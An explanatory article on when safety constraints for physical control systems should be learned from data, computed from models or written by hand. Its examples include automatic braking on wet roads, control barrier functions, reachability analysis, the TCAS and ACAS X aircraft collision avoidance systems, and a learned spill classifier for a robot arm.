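# When to learn a safety constraint from data and when to design it by hand

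## What is a safety constraint, and which parts of it can be learned?

A safety constraint is a rule that forbids some states or actions of a controlled system. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant, such as the position and speed of a car. An action is whatever the controller can choose at that instant, such as how hard to brake. Aircraft, robots, power plants and medical devices all operate under such rules. People write hand-designed constraints from physics, experience or regulation. Algorithms derive computed constraints from a stated model of the system and a stated set of failures. For learned constraints, a program uses data to fit the boundary between what is permitted and what is forbidden.

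Choosing among these is hardest when data are expensive, dangerous or impossible to collect. For example, the best data for learning where a crash begins would come from actual crashes.

### A car, an obstacle and a wet road

The state of a car driving straight at a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer, consists of its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. The failure set contains the states that count as failure in themselves, which here are all the states in which the car has run into the obstacle (d below zero).

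A useful safety constraint has to keep a system out of its whole unsafe set, which consists of the failure set and every state from which failure is unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Failure here means contact with the wall, which has not happened yet, but the car cannot brake in time to prevent it. A car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so if its distance d from the wall is less than v²/(2a), it will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

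Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives the braking distance of an average family car from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) as 56 m on a dry road and 80 m on a wet one. Those distances imply decelerations of about 6.9 and 4.8 m/s². Suppose an automatic brake is set to use the dry-road deceleration and to brake as late as that value allows. On a wet road, it starts braking 56 m from the obstacle but needs 80 m to stop, so the car hits the obstacle at about 55 km/h.

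| Speed | Braking distance, dry | Braking distance, wet | Speed at contact if braking on a wet road starts at the dry distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 20 m | 27 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 36 m | 52 m | 44 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 56 m | 80 m | 55 km/h |
| 110 km/h | 67 m | 97 m | 61 km/h |

The formula v²/(2a) is correct in every row. Only the value of a is wrong, and a good value is hard to find. In the Danish road-standard formula, given in Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024), a equals gravitational acceleration times the sum of the road's slope and its friction coefficient (the grip force between tyre and road as a fraction of the weight on the tyre). On a level road, the two Queensland figures correspond to coefficients of about 0.70 and 0.49. But friction depends on tyre pressure, tread, pavement, water, mud, snow and ice, and it falls as speed rises, according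 to a 1994 American highway design guide excerpted by the University of Idaho. Professional drivers in Trafitec's braking trials reached 7.2 to 8.5 m/s² on wet roads, enough to stop from 100 km/h in 45 to 54 m, which is shorter than Queensland's figure for a dry road. A stop from that speed on a wet road can therefore take anywhere from 45 to 80 m, and whoever writes the constraint has to choose a value of a.

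### From a set of states to a limit on actions

A safety filter is a component that passes a controller's action if it is safe and changes it if it is not. The controller can be a person, and *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies safety filters to motorsport drivers. The everyday example is automatic emergency braking, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires on light vehicles. Engineers like safety filters because they can verify the filter separately from the controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes.

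A filter needs a test that it can apply at every instant. One such test uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state, non-negative on a safe region, whose allowed rate of decrease keeps the system inside that region. For the car, h = d − v²/(2a) will do. It measures the road left over after a full stop. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem of the 1940s by Nagumo, under which a system stays in the region exactly when h never decreases on the region's boundary. The modern condition extends this to the interior:

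dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the chosen action, and α is a positive constant. Ames and colleagues allow any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does and reaches zero at h = 0.

If u is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). With α set to 1 per second, a car at 100 km/h on a dry road may coast until it is 84 m from the obstacle. If it is still travelling at 100 km/h at 70 m, h is 14 m and the car must brake at 3.4 m/s² or more, about half of what its brakes can deliver. At 56 m and the same speed, it must brake fully. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter applies the one closest to what the driver asked for.

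Full braking at the assumed rate would hold h constant, but if the wet road allows only 70% of that rate, h falls by about 8 m every second at 100 km/h with the brakes fully on. Ames and colleagues note that their condition drives a system back into the safe region after noise or modelling error has pushed it out. But that requires an action that can raise h, and a car with too little road left has no such action.

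Deriving h by hand is feasible for a car on a line and seldom for anything much more complicated. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method that computes the unsafe set from the failure set and a model of how the system moves. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use it in this form (with u again for the action):

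V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) }

Here s is the state, and the margin function ℓ(s) is negative when the system has failed and positive otherwise. For the car, ℓ(s) is d. The model f(s, u) gives the state one time step after taking action u in state s. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will reach from s onwards if it takes the best possible actions. The maximum picks the best action at each step, and the minimum keeps the smallest margin along the way. If V(s) is negative, s is in the unsafe set.

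For example, a car is 20 m from the obstacle and moving at 15 m/s, and full braking cuts its speed by 5 m/s in each one-second step. Under full braking, the distance at successive steps is 20, 7.5, 0 and −2.5 m, if the model continues past the contact. Any gentler braking ends at a lower value, so V = −2.5 and the car can't avoid a collision, even though it is still 20 m away. The formula d − v²/(2a) gives the same result, 20 − 22.5 = −2.5, but the recursion needs only ℓ and f. Nakamura and colleagues' filter uses the original controller while V is positive and otherwise switches to the action that attains the maximum.

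### Four parts that people can write, compute or learn

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) divides a control problem into a model of the system, a cost function for the task and a set of constraints. Each can have a part known beforehand and a part that must be learned from data. A safety constraint can itself be divided into four parts, labeled here with the symbols from the formulas above: a decision about what counts as failure (ℓ), a description of how the system moves (f, or the number a), the resulting limit on actions (h or V), and an added safety margin.

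| Part | Written | Computed | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | "d below zero" | rarely possible | a classifier trained on labelled camera images |
| How the system moves | constant deceleration a | a detailed tyre simulation | a model fitted to recorded stops |
| The limit on actions | a fixed following distance | the recursion for V | a boundary fitted to the outcomes of past actions |
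| The safety margin | always assume a wet road | the worst case over a range of friction | a threshold tuned to observed errors |

A decision on one row leaves the others open, and many designs mix the columns.

**What counts as failure.** Failure is easy to define when it is a matter of geometry. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines the constraint for a car on a test track as half the track's width minus the car's distance from the centreline. This distance is measured from the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel can cross the edge without violating the constraint. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without emptying it. Spilling is easy to see but hard to express in positions and distances, so they trained a classifier on observations labelled safe or failed. A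 person still has to decide that emptying the bag is a failure, even if a model can predict that it will happen.

**How the system moves.** The wet-road crash came from an error in this part. Sahin and colleagues measured how such errors affect a filter in a simulated car driven at the limit of its grip. They tested every combination of nine friction settings for the filter and the same nine values for the road, with 30 runs each. When the setting matched the road, the car never left the track. On a road with friction 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of runs with the filter set to 0.92 and in 17% with it set to 0.52. This agrees with the braking example, where overestimating grip causes the collision. At a true friction of 0.92, however, the car left the track in 40% of runs when the setting was 0.20 too low and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. Underestimating a only makes a braking car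 lose time, but in a corner, steering and braking commands meant for a slippery road can send a car with good grip off the track. An engineer therefore cannot always make a constraint safe by using pessimistic assumptions in the model.

A system can instead learn the model from data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes a method that takes the failure set as given, learns the dynamics, and trains a filter that avoids both failures and the regions where the learned model is uncertain. The region where the data are dense enough to trust, called the validity domain, grows as the system collects more data. The method has no rigorous guarantee. An estimate can also become accurate too late. In a simulated highway in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), the friction estimate updates only after the car has entered a new stretch of road. If an obstacle lies on or beyond a slippery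 stretch, braking alone may no longer prevent a collision by the time the estimate is right.

**The limit on actions.** Given ℓ and f, the recursion determines the limit, but computing it exactly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Sahin and colleagues' vehicle model has eight state variables, so they trained a neural network to approximate V, using a stated model of the car and no crashes on a real road. They describe the result as uncertified. (Certification is evidence, by proof or by test, that a constraint meets a stated level of reliability.) Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, learned the set of permitted actions without a model, from the outcomes of trying actions. On a toy model of a hovering craft, this took 196 samples over 20 episodes, four of which ended in failure.

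The **safety margin** has to cover errors in the constraint's other parts. Highway engineers set theirs by hand. The 1994 guide bases its design stopping distances on wet roads, and the Federal Highway Administration adds that longer distances increase the margin for error for all drivers. Sahin and colleagues also tried a computed margin, taking the worst case over a band of 10% either side of the assumed friction. On tracks absent from training, at friction 0.92, the car stayed within the edges in every run and averaged 12.66 m/s, against 13.07 m/s without the band. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) uses a learned margin, which the controller tunes while driving from statistics of the car body's response, without needing an accurate estimate of road friction.

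The guarantee a constraint can provide depends on its least certain part. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, those that hold with at least a stated probability, and those that a penalty encourages the system to respect. A proof about h formally belongs to the first and strongest class, but on the road it is only as reliable as the value of a used in it.

### Two errors with different prices

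A constraint makes a false safe error when it permits a dangerous state or action, and a false unsafe error when it forbids a harmless one. With the dry-road value, the automatic brake makes a false safe error in the rain and hits the obstacle at 55 km/h. With the wet-road value, it makes false unsafe errors on a dry road, braking 24 m earlier than necessary. A conservative constraint makes many false unsafe errors in order to avoid false safe ones.

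Which error is worse depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a filter on F-16 fighters that takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Lift doors should almost never fail to detect a person, but it is acceptable for them to reopen unnecessarily. The high-level requirements for the F-16 system rank "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. During its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The system prevents no collisions when it is off, so false unsafe errors can lead to the accidents that the constraint is meant to prevent.

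Car regulation has run into the same acceptance problem. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports NHTSA's estimate that its emergency braking rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. It also quotes the president of the carmakers' association, who said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's administrator, who wanted the systems to be reliable and trusted by drivers first.

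A given filter can accept fewer unsafe actions only by refusing more safe ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this trade-off in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block, and a filter scores each proposed action and refuses those that score above a threshold. They used held-out unsafe actions to set the threshold so that the probability of accepting a new unsafe action is no higher than a chosen limit. One filter used the planner's internal summary of the camera images, and another used a separate summary trained only on safety labels.

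| Permitted rate of false safe errors | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused, planner's summary | 67% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| Safe actions refused, separate safety summary | 28% | 21% | 16% | 11% | 4% |

At a permitted false safe rate of 20%, the two filters are equally good. The better information helps only when false safe errors have to be rare, as they usually do in safety work. A constraint can also meet its overall error rate while missing a much larger share of one kind of unsafe action. At the 2% setting, both filters let through about 2% of all unsafe actions, but the filter that used the planner's summary, which did not include the block, let through 15% of the unsafe actions that the block caused, compared with 3% for the other filter.

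### What the data cost

Logs of ordinary operation are the easiest data to collect, but they mostly record what went well. In Mootz and colleagues' study, 17% of the logged actions were unsafe, but only because the ball moved at random in a simulator. A log of careful driving would contain very few unsafe actions. Logs also cover only the behaviour that produced them, so the study's error bound applies to the random actions in the log and not yet to the actions a planner would propose.

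Simulation produces failures at almost no cost. Sahin and colleagues' friction experiment took 2,430 runs, and about 90% of runs ended off the track at the largest mismatches they reported for the test car's estimated friction. No one could do that with real cars. But the simulator has errors. On the test track, their real car's acceleration differed from the model's prediction by up to 3.2 m/s² in one direction, nearly half the braking deceleration of a family car on a dry road.

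Expert labeling takes people's time and sometimes puts them at risk. A simulator can label its own states, as in Nakamura and colleagues' simulated driving task, but outside a simulator a person usually has to label them. Some labels depend on judgments that only experienced people can make. To find out when the F-16 system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds and angles, start the recovery when they felt they had to, and then rate its timing and their own anxiety. Hobbs and colleagues report the resulting criterion, which is that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

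Physical trials can check all of this, but they are expensive, so they tend to be few and cautious. Sahin and colleagues tested four friction settings on a full-size car, on dry pavement, with a professional driver trying to leave the track. The car stayed within the track edges each time. However, the simulation had predicted no failures at any of these settings, and the team did not test the next settings out, where simulated failures begin. Two consecutive drives at the same setting also differed by 23 percentage points in how often the filter stepped in, so you can learn little about rates from a handful of runs, and rarer failures take more runs to rule out.

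Real failures give the most information about where the boundary lies, but the harm they cause ranges from none to loss of life. Massiani and colleagues' four failures occurred in a few lines of code and harmed no one. Nakamura and colleagues could include unsafe demonstrations in their robot arm's training data because the worst outcome was sweets spilled on a table.

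## What does it take to design a constraint without learning it?

Mid-air collisions are too rare to learn much from, and nobody can stage them to collect data. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for transport jets at about one per 650 million flight hours. Engineers have built two generations of collision avoidance systems without fitting a boundary to examples of collisions. Experts wrote the rules of the first, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). For the second, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), an algorithm computes the main decisions from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The two systems are unusually easy to compare because they give pilots the same kinds of instruction.

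### TCAS: rules written by experts

Two airliner collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, led the US Congress to require TCAS on large passenger aircraft. TCAS backs up air traffic control and is most active in the last minute before a possible collision. Its instructions, called resolution advisories, limit the aircraft's vertical speed. "Do not climb", for example, forbids every vertical speed above zero. The failure set consists of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

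In outline, TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines at constant speed. If the time to the closest approach and the predicted miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming in each case that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates steadily. TCAS picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, and then the mildest advisory in that direction that achieves a required separation. For example, if the requirement is 400 ft and a descent at 1,500 ft/min achieves it, TCAS does not advise a descent at 2,500 ft/min.

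The full logic is far longer, because sensors are noisy, pilots vary and some encounters involve several aircraft. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, counts 744 pages in the volume of the TCAS standard that defines it. Experts tuned these rules by hand for many years, and Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, mention "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". The standard gives the logic as pseudocode, which people then translate into software. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, quotes an engineer on the successor project as saying that only "a small set of people" really understood it.

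This made TCAS slow to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that correcting one part of the logic had unexpected effects on other parts, and that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate although it contained few changes.

TCAS prevents collisions. Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest it cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one of two aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both do and both crews comply. But more than 80% of its alerts occur when the aircraft are safely separated. Just over half of the alerts recorded around busy US airports came from one routine situation, in which two aircraft pass 500 ft apart vertically and the pilots can see each other. When two level aircraft approach head-on with that separation, TCAS always alerts. The number of these false unsafe errors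 grew with traffic, and nobody could easily change the rules to remove them without affecting safety.

### ACAS X: a table computed from a model

The US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Its designers model collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, in which a system moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action, and events carry penalties. An algorithm then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in each state.

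The designers first choose the states. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a version that uses five variables to represent an encounter: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they might come too close horizontally, and the status of the current advisory. Dividing these into 31, 25, 25, 41 and 19 values gives a grid of about 15 million states. The designers chose to reduce all the information about horizontal positions and speeds to a single time because the grid would otherwise be too large. Three more variables with 25 values each would raise the number of states to about 236 billion.

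The transition model comes next, and it gives the probability of each possible next state for each action. In the ACAS X model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones, and the pilot responds to an advisory after a random delay. TCAS instead predicts a single future for each advisory.

The designers then set the costs. Asmar and Kochenderfer list these among others:

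| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Issuing an alert | 0.0025 |
| Reversing an advisory, for example from climb to descend | 0.008 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Weakening an advisory | 0.001 |

One near-collision therefore carries the same penalty as 400 alerts. Suppose that in some state the chance of a near-collision is 1% if the system stays silent and 0.1% if it advises a climb. The expected penalty is 0.01 for silence and 0.0025 + 0.001 = 0.0035 for the climb, where 0.0025 is the penalty for the alert, so ACAS X advises the climb. If the chances are instead 0.2% with silence and zero with a climb, the expected penalties are 0.002 and 0.0025, so ACAS X stays silent.

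Real encounters last many steps, and dynamic programming extends the calculation to all of them:

Jₖ(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here Jₖ(s) is the lowest expected cost over the next k steps from state s, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and J₀ is zero everywhere. The algorithm starts at the moment of a potential collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. This resembles the recursion for V in the braking example, but J averages over outcomes, while V shows whether the best possible actions avoid failure. Because of this averaging, the resulting constraint can permit a small chance of collision to avoid many alerts.

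Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that an early version of the collision avoidance logic took about 10 minutes to compute on a desktop computer and filled about 300 MB. The result included a rule that TCAS lacked, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it can be best to delay the alert until it becomes clearer which one will end up higher, because an early guess might be wrong and need reversing.

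Much of the constraint in ACAS X is still written by hand rather than computed. In flight, the system estimates the probability of each state once per second and averages the costs in the table accordingly. It then adds costs that people have written by hand and selects the action with the lowest total cost. One of these handwritten costs is infinite and rules out all advisories within roughly 1,000 ft of the ground. Others keep the two aircraft from manoeuvring in the same direction. ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS on large aircraft, needs 362 algorithms in addition to its tables, and its standard takes 489 pages to define them.

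The last steps are simulation and revision. Holland and colleagues went through nine rounds in fifteen months. In the first round, ACAS X produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. By the ninth round, ACAS X reversed its advisories about two-thirds less often than TCAS. This didn't require rewriting any decision rules, but someone still had to notice the problem and decide that pilots would find it unacceptable.

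### Where the data enter

Recordings of real flights inform the design of ACAS X mainly through encounter models, and its designers did not fit its boundary to encounters labelled safe or unsafe. An encounter model is a probabilistic model of how aircraft move when they are near each other. For the US model, researchers took nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, extracted the encounters and fitted two Bayesian networks to them. (A Bayesian network is a probability model that represents which variables depend on which others.) One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other the changes from each moment to the next.

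A model built from records of mostly uneventful flights can support a test of rare failures. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data to build such a model, then generated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. At a rate of one collision per 650 million flight hours, the original recordings would contain about 0.02 collisions on average. The method depends on dangerous encounters combining the same elements as ordinary ones. When a new type of aircraft has no flight records, the modellers rely on expert judgement.

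Estimating how often nuisance alerts occur takes less extrapolation because they are common. Holland and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts in 21 busy areas to see what ACAS X would have done.

Flight data therefore shape the constraint indirectly. They influence the models, and people change the costs when simulations expose unwanted behaviour. People also decide what counts as a near-collision, which variables describe an encounter and how many alerts are worth issuing to prevent one failure. Stroeve points out that the ACAS Xa standard contains neither the decision model nor the cost function behind the tables. A manufacturer can install the tables without being able to see the reasons for their recommendations, a problem similar to the old one with TCAS.

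### How the two systems compare

| ACAS X compared with TCAS | US simulations (Holland and colleagues) | European simulations (EUROCONTROL) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety when pilots follow advisories | Near-collision risk 59% lower | Safety benefit 16–24% greater |
| Safety when one pilot does not | Not reported | Safety benefit about 47% greater |
| Number of advisories | 50% or 59% lower (the paper gives both) | About 60% lower |
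| Advisories to climb or descend, the most disruptive kind | 28% lower | Not in the summary |

The reduction in alerts looks solid, since it is similar on two continents. Holland and colleagues found 67% fewer alerts in the routine encounters with 500 ft of vertical separation. The safety gain is less certain. The two studies tested different versions on different encounters, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but it probably matters that Holland and colleagues measured performance on the same US data they had used for tuning.

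TCAS did better in a few respects. Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, it was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. It issued advisories in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. In the encounters where only TCAS issued an advisory, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from this in its simulations. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa for European operations, and its *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers both as systems mandated in Europe.

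Stroeve's more recent evaluation gives a reason for caution. Earlier studies usually simulated each encounter without altimeter errors, then added the errors to the final separation. Stroeve included the errors in the simulation, where they can change which advisory the system issues, and ran four sets of 50,000 encounters.

| Type of encounter | Rise in estimated near-collision probability, TCAS | Rise, ACAS Xa |
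|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The older method underestimated risk for both systems, but more for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that its designers may have tuned it too closely to the simplified treatment of altimeter errors. This would be a form of overfitting, even though nobody trained the system on labelled examples. The large percentages for ACAS Xa partly reflect a low starting point, because without sensor errors it was considerably safer than TCAS in encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed. How the pilots responded made much more difference than which system they had.

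Computing the table was a small part of the work of developing ACAS Xa. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, and a later evaluation in normal operations lasted nine months and led to further changes. Thirteen years passed between the start of formal research and the European validation report. A computed constraint is much quicker to revise than a written one, but each revision still needs testing, and regulators, manufacturers and pilots have to accept the result.

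### Checking the table by proof

Simulation can estimate how often a constraint fails, but it cannot rule out failures in situations it did not sample. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) used mathematical proof to check the advice in the table.

They first derived a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows the advisory cannot have a near-collision. Part of the formula is the braking car's stopping distance, applied vertically. An aircraft descending at speed v when the pilot starts to pull up with acceleration a sinks a further v²/(2a) before it levels off. At 3,000 ft/min, with the assumed acceleration of a quarter of gravity, that is 155 ft. Adding the required separation of 100 ft, an aircraft in level flight that passes underneath at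 the lowest point must be more than 255 ft below the height at which the manoeuvre began.

The researchers then proved, with software that checks every line of the argument, that an aircraft receiving only advisories that satisfy these formulas never has a near-collision. Next, they compared the formulas with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. This was feasible because the formulas cover the whole future of an encounter, so each point needed only arithmetic, not simulation.

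With a pilot delay of three seconds, 97.7% of the points passed, meaning that either the advice was provably safe or no available advisory would have been. Jeannin and colleagues report these two groups together. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice could lead to a near-collision and a different advisory would have been provably safe.

In one of these encounters, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards another that is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. They will pass each other horizontally in 22 seconds. If neither changes course, they cross in altitude after 12 seconds and are about 1,000 ft apart when they pass. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The first aircraft levels off after climbing 155 ft, the second continues down, and they pass with 67 ft between them. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of the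 time until the aircraft met horizontally, the single variable the designers had used to represent the horizontal geometry, so they set about improving that estimate.

The 2.3% is a share of grid points, not flights, and many of the points describe situations that seldom occur. The proof also left out the later advisories with which ACAS X would correct itself in many of the counterexamples, and the hand-written penalties that the system adds in flight. But it assumed perfect sensors and two aircraft flying in straight lines horizontally, with the other aircraft also holding its vertical speed. These assumptions best fit the encounters with the least risk. In Stroeve's simulations, both systems had almost no near-collisions in straight flight, and the risk arose when aircraft turned or changed their vertical speed.

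### How written and computed constraints fail

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft carrying TCAS collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, while the second crew descended as TCAS advised. TCAS could still have prevented the collision by advising the second crew to climb, but its rules did not allow a reversal in this situation. Engineers later added a rule that does, and standard procedures now give a TCAS advisory priority over a controller's instruction.

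A new rule of this kind only covers the situation that prompted it. ACAS X addresses the problem more generally by modelling pilots who respond late or not at all. In the European simulations, its safety gain was largest when one pilot ignored the advisory. But a computed constraint doesn't account for situations its model leaves out. The early version of ACAS X described in 2012 issued over a third more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways side by side. Its designers had not modelled these approaches because they are seldom dangerous, and later computed a separate table for them.

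Some failures fall outside what a constraint covers. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended and that the accident shows the need for a version of ACAS X for helicopters.

Wrong parameters are harder to spot than missing situations, because the rule looks complete. TCAS assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to respond. If a crew told to climb at 1,500 ft/min takes ten, their aircraft ends up 125 ft lower than predicted, which is more than the 100 ft that separates a near-collision from a miss. Modeling slower pilots helps but does not remove the problem. In one of Stroeve's simulated encounters with ACAS Xa, a crew responded so slowly to "level off" that the advice had changed to "descend" by the time they acted. The other aircraft had started to climb, and the result was a near-collision.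 When the same crew did not respond at all, the aircraft passed 450 ft apart.

Designers usually handle uncertain parameters by widening the margin, which makes the system too cautious. TCAS has no information about what the pilots intend, so thresholds wide enough to trigger an alert for an aircraft that fails to level off will also trigger alerts for the many that level off as planned. Katz and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts cause fatigue and distrust among pilots. The engineer quoted by Rosenkrans described the extreme case, a perfectly safe system that alerts all the time.

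Caution can stop a drone from reaching its destination. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also gives guidance on staying well clear of other traffic. Stroeve simulated two drones on courses that converged at 45 degrees. The one that followed the guidance kept turning away and then back towards its route, and it never got past the other. They stayed 1.4 km apart, so the encounter was a success by the usual safety measure. The guidance was sensible at each moment, but nothing in it ensured that the drone would eventually get through.

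### Why barrier functions are hard to write by hand

The proof behind a control barrier function avoids some of these problems, but it is hard to find a function for which the proof holds.

The simplest function often fails as a constraint. For the braking car, that function is the distance to the obstacle, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on how hard the car is braking at that moment, so the filter can't use the condition on h to choose an action. The function d − v²/(2a) works because it is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

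This suggests a general recipe, in which the designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, predicts the smallest margin the system will reach while carrying it out, and uses that margin as h. If h is not negative, the manoeuvre will still keep the system safe. For a car on a line, full braking is always the best manoeuvre, but for a car that can steer, the best choice might be to brake, swerve left or swerve right, depending on its speed, its grip and the shape of the road. A poor choice of manoeuvre still gives a valid h, but it forbids many states from which a better manoeuvre would have kept the system safe.

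A safe region can be laborious to describe even for a fixed manoeuvre. Jeannin and colleagues assumed a single advisory, straight flight and perfect sensing for their safe regions, which are closely related to barrier functions. The boundary for an immediate response still consists of parabolas and straight lines in six cases, which they worked out by hand and then verified with a theorem prover. They left turning aircraft to future work. If a system's response has no simple formula, as with a tyre whose grip changes with speed, load and steering angle, it may be impossible to write the boundary down exactly.

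At every point on the boundary of the safe region, the system must also have an action, within the limits of its brakes, engines or control surfaces, that keeps the proposed function h from falling below zero. A single exception invalidates the guarantee, and it is likely to occur at an unusual combination of speeds and positions that nobody thought to check. Designers can make the proof easier by shrinking the safe region until simple bounds suffice, but this also excludes harmless states.

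Barrier functions that are each valid alone can also conflict. Suppose an aircraft is flying level between two others, one closing in from above and one from below. The barrier function for the upper aircraft is satisfied if the pilot descends, and the one for the lower aircraft if the pilot climbs, but there may be no vertical speed that satisfies both. To prevent this, the designer has to exclude the states that lead to the conflict, which requires a new function for all three aircraft together.

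## What if people can recognise a failure but cannot write it down?

The designers of TCAS and ACAS X could define failure with two numbers, 500 ft and 100 ft. Nobody has such numbers for a spilled drink or a toppled stack of plates, although anyone can recognise these failures. Without a definition of failure, an expert cannot set a threshold by hand and an algorithm cannot compute a constraint. This is the strongest case for learning a constraint from data. People mark the moments in recordings when they see a failure, and a program fits the failure set to those marks.

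### From labelled images to a safety filter

For example, Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They first recorded 1,300 trajectories, each a sequence of camera images and actions. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled sweets onto the table in the other 150. The researchers then labelled the images that showed a failure, without having to judge whether a spill was about to happen.

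Next, they trained a world model, a program that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Its encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from the last three and the action. The latent state plays the same role as distance and speed in the braking car example, but it has about 98,000 numbers, and nobody chose what they represent. Training the transition model requires only unlabelled recordings.

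The labels come in at the third step, when a classifier learns to compute the margin function ℓ from the latent state z, with positive scores for safe images and negative ones for failures. Training minimises a two-sided hinge loss:

loss = average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

Here δ is a small positive number. If δ is 0.5, a safe image with a score of 0.8 adds nothing to its group's average, and one with a score of 0.2 adds 0.3. A failed image with a score of −0.1 has the correct sign but is too close to zero, so it adds 0.4. Without δ, a classifier could reach a loss of zero by scoring every image zero. Because the loss averages the two groups separately, a few hundred images of spills can count as much as many thousands of safe ones.

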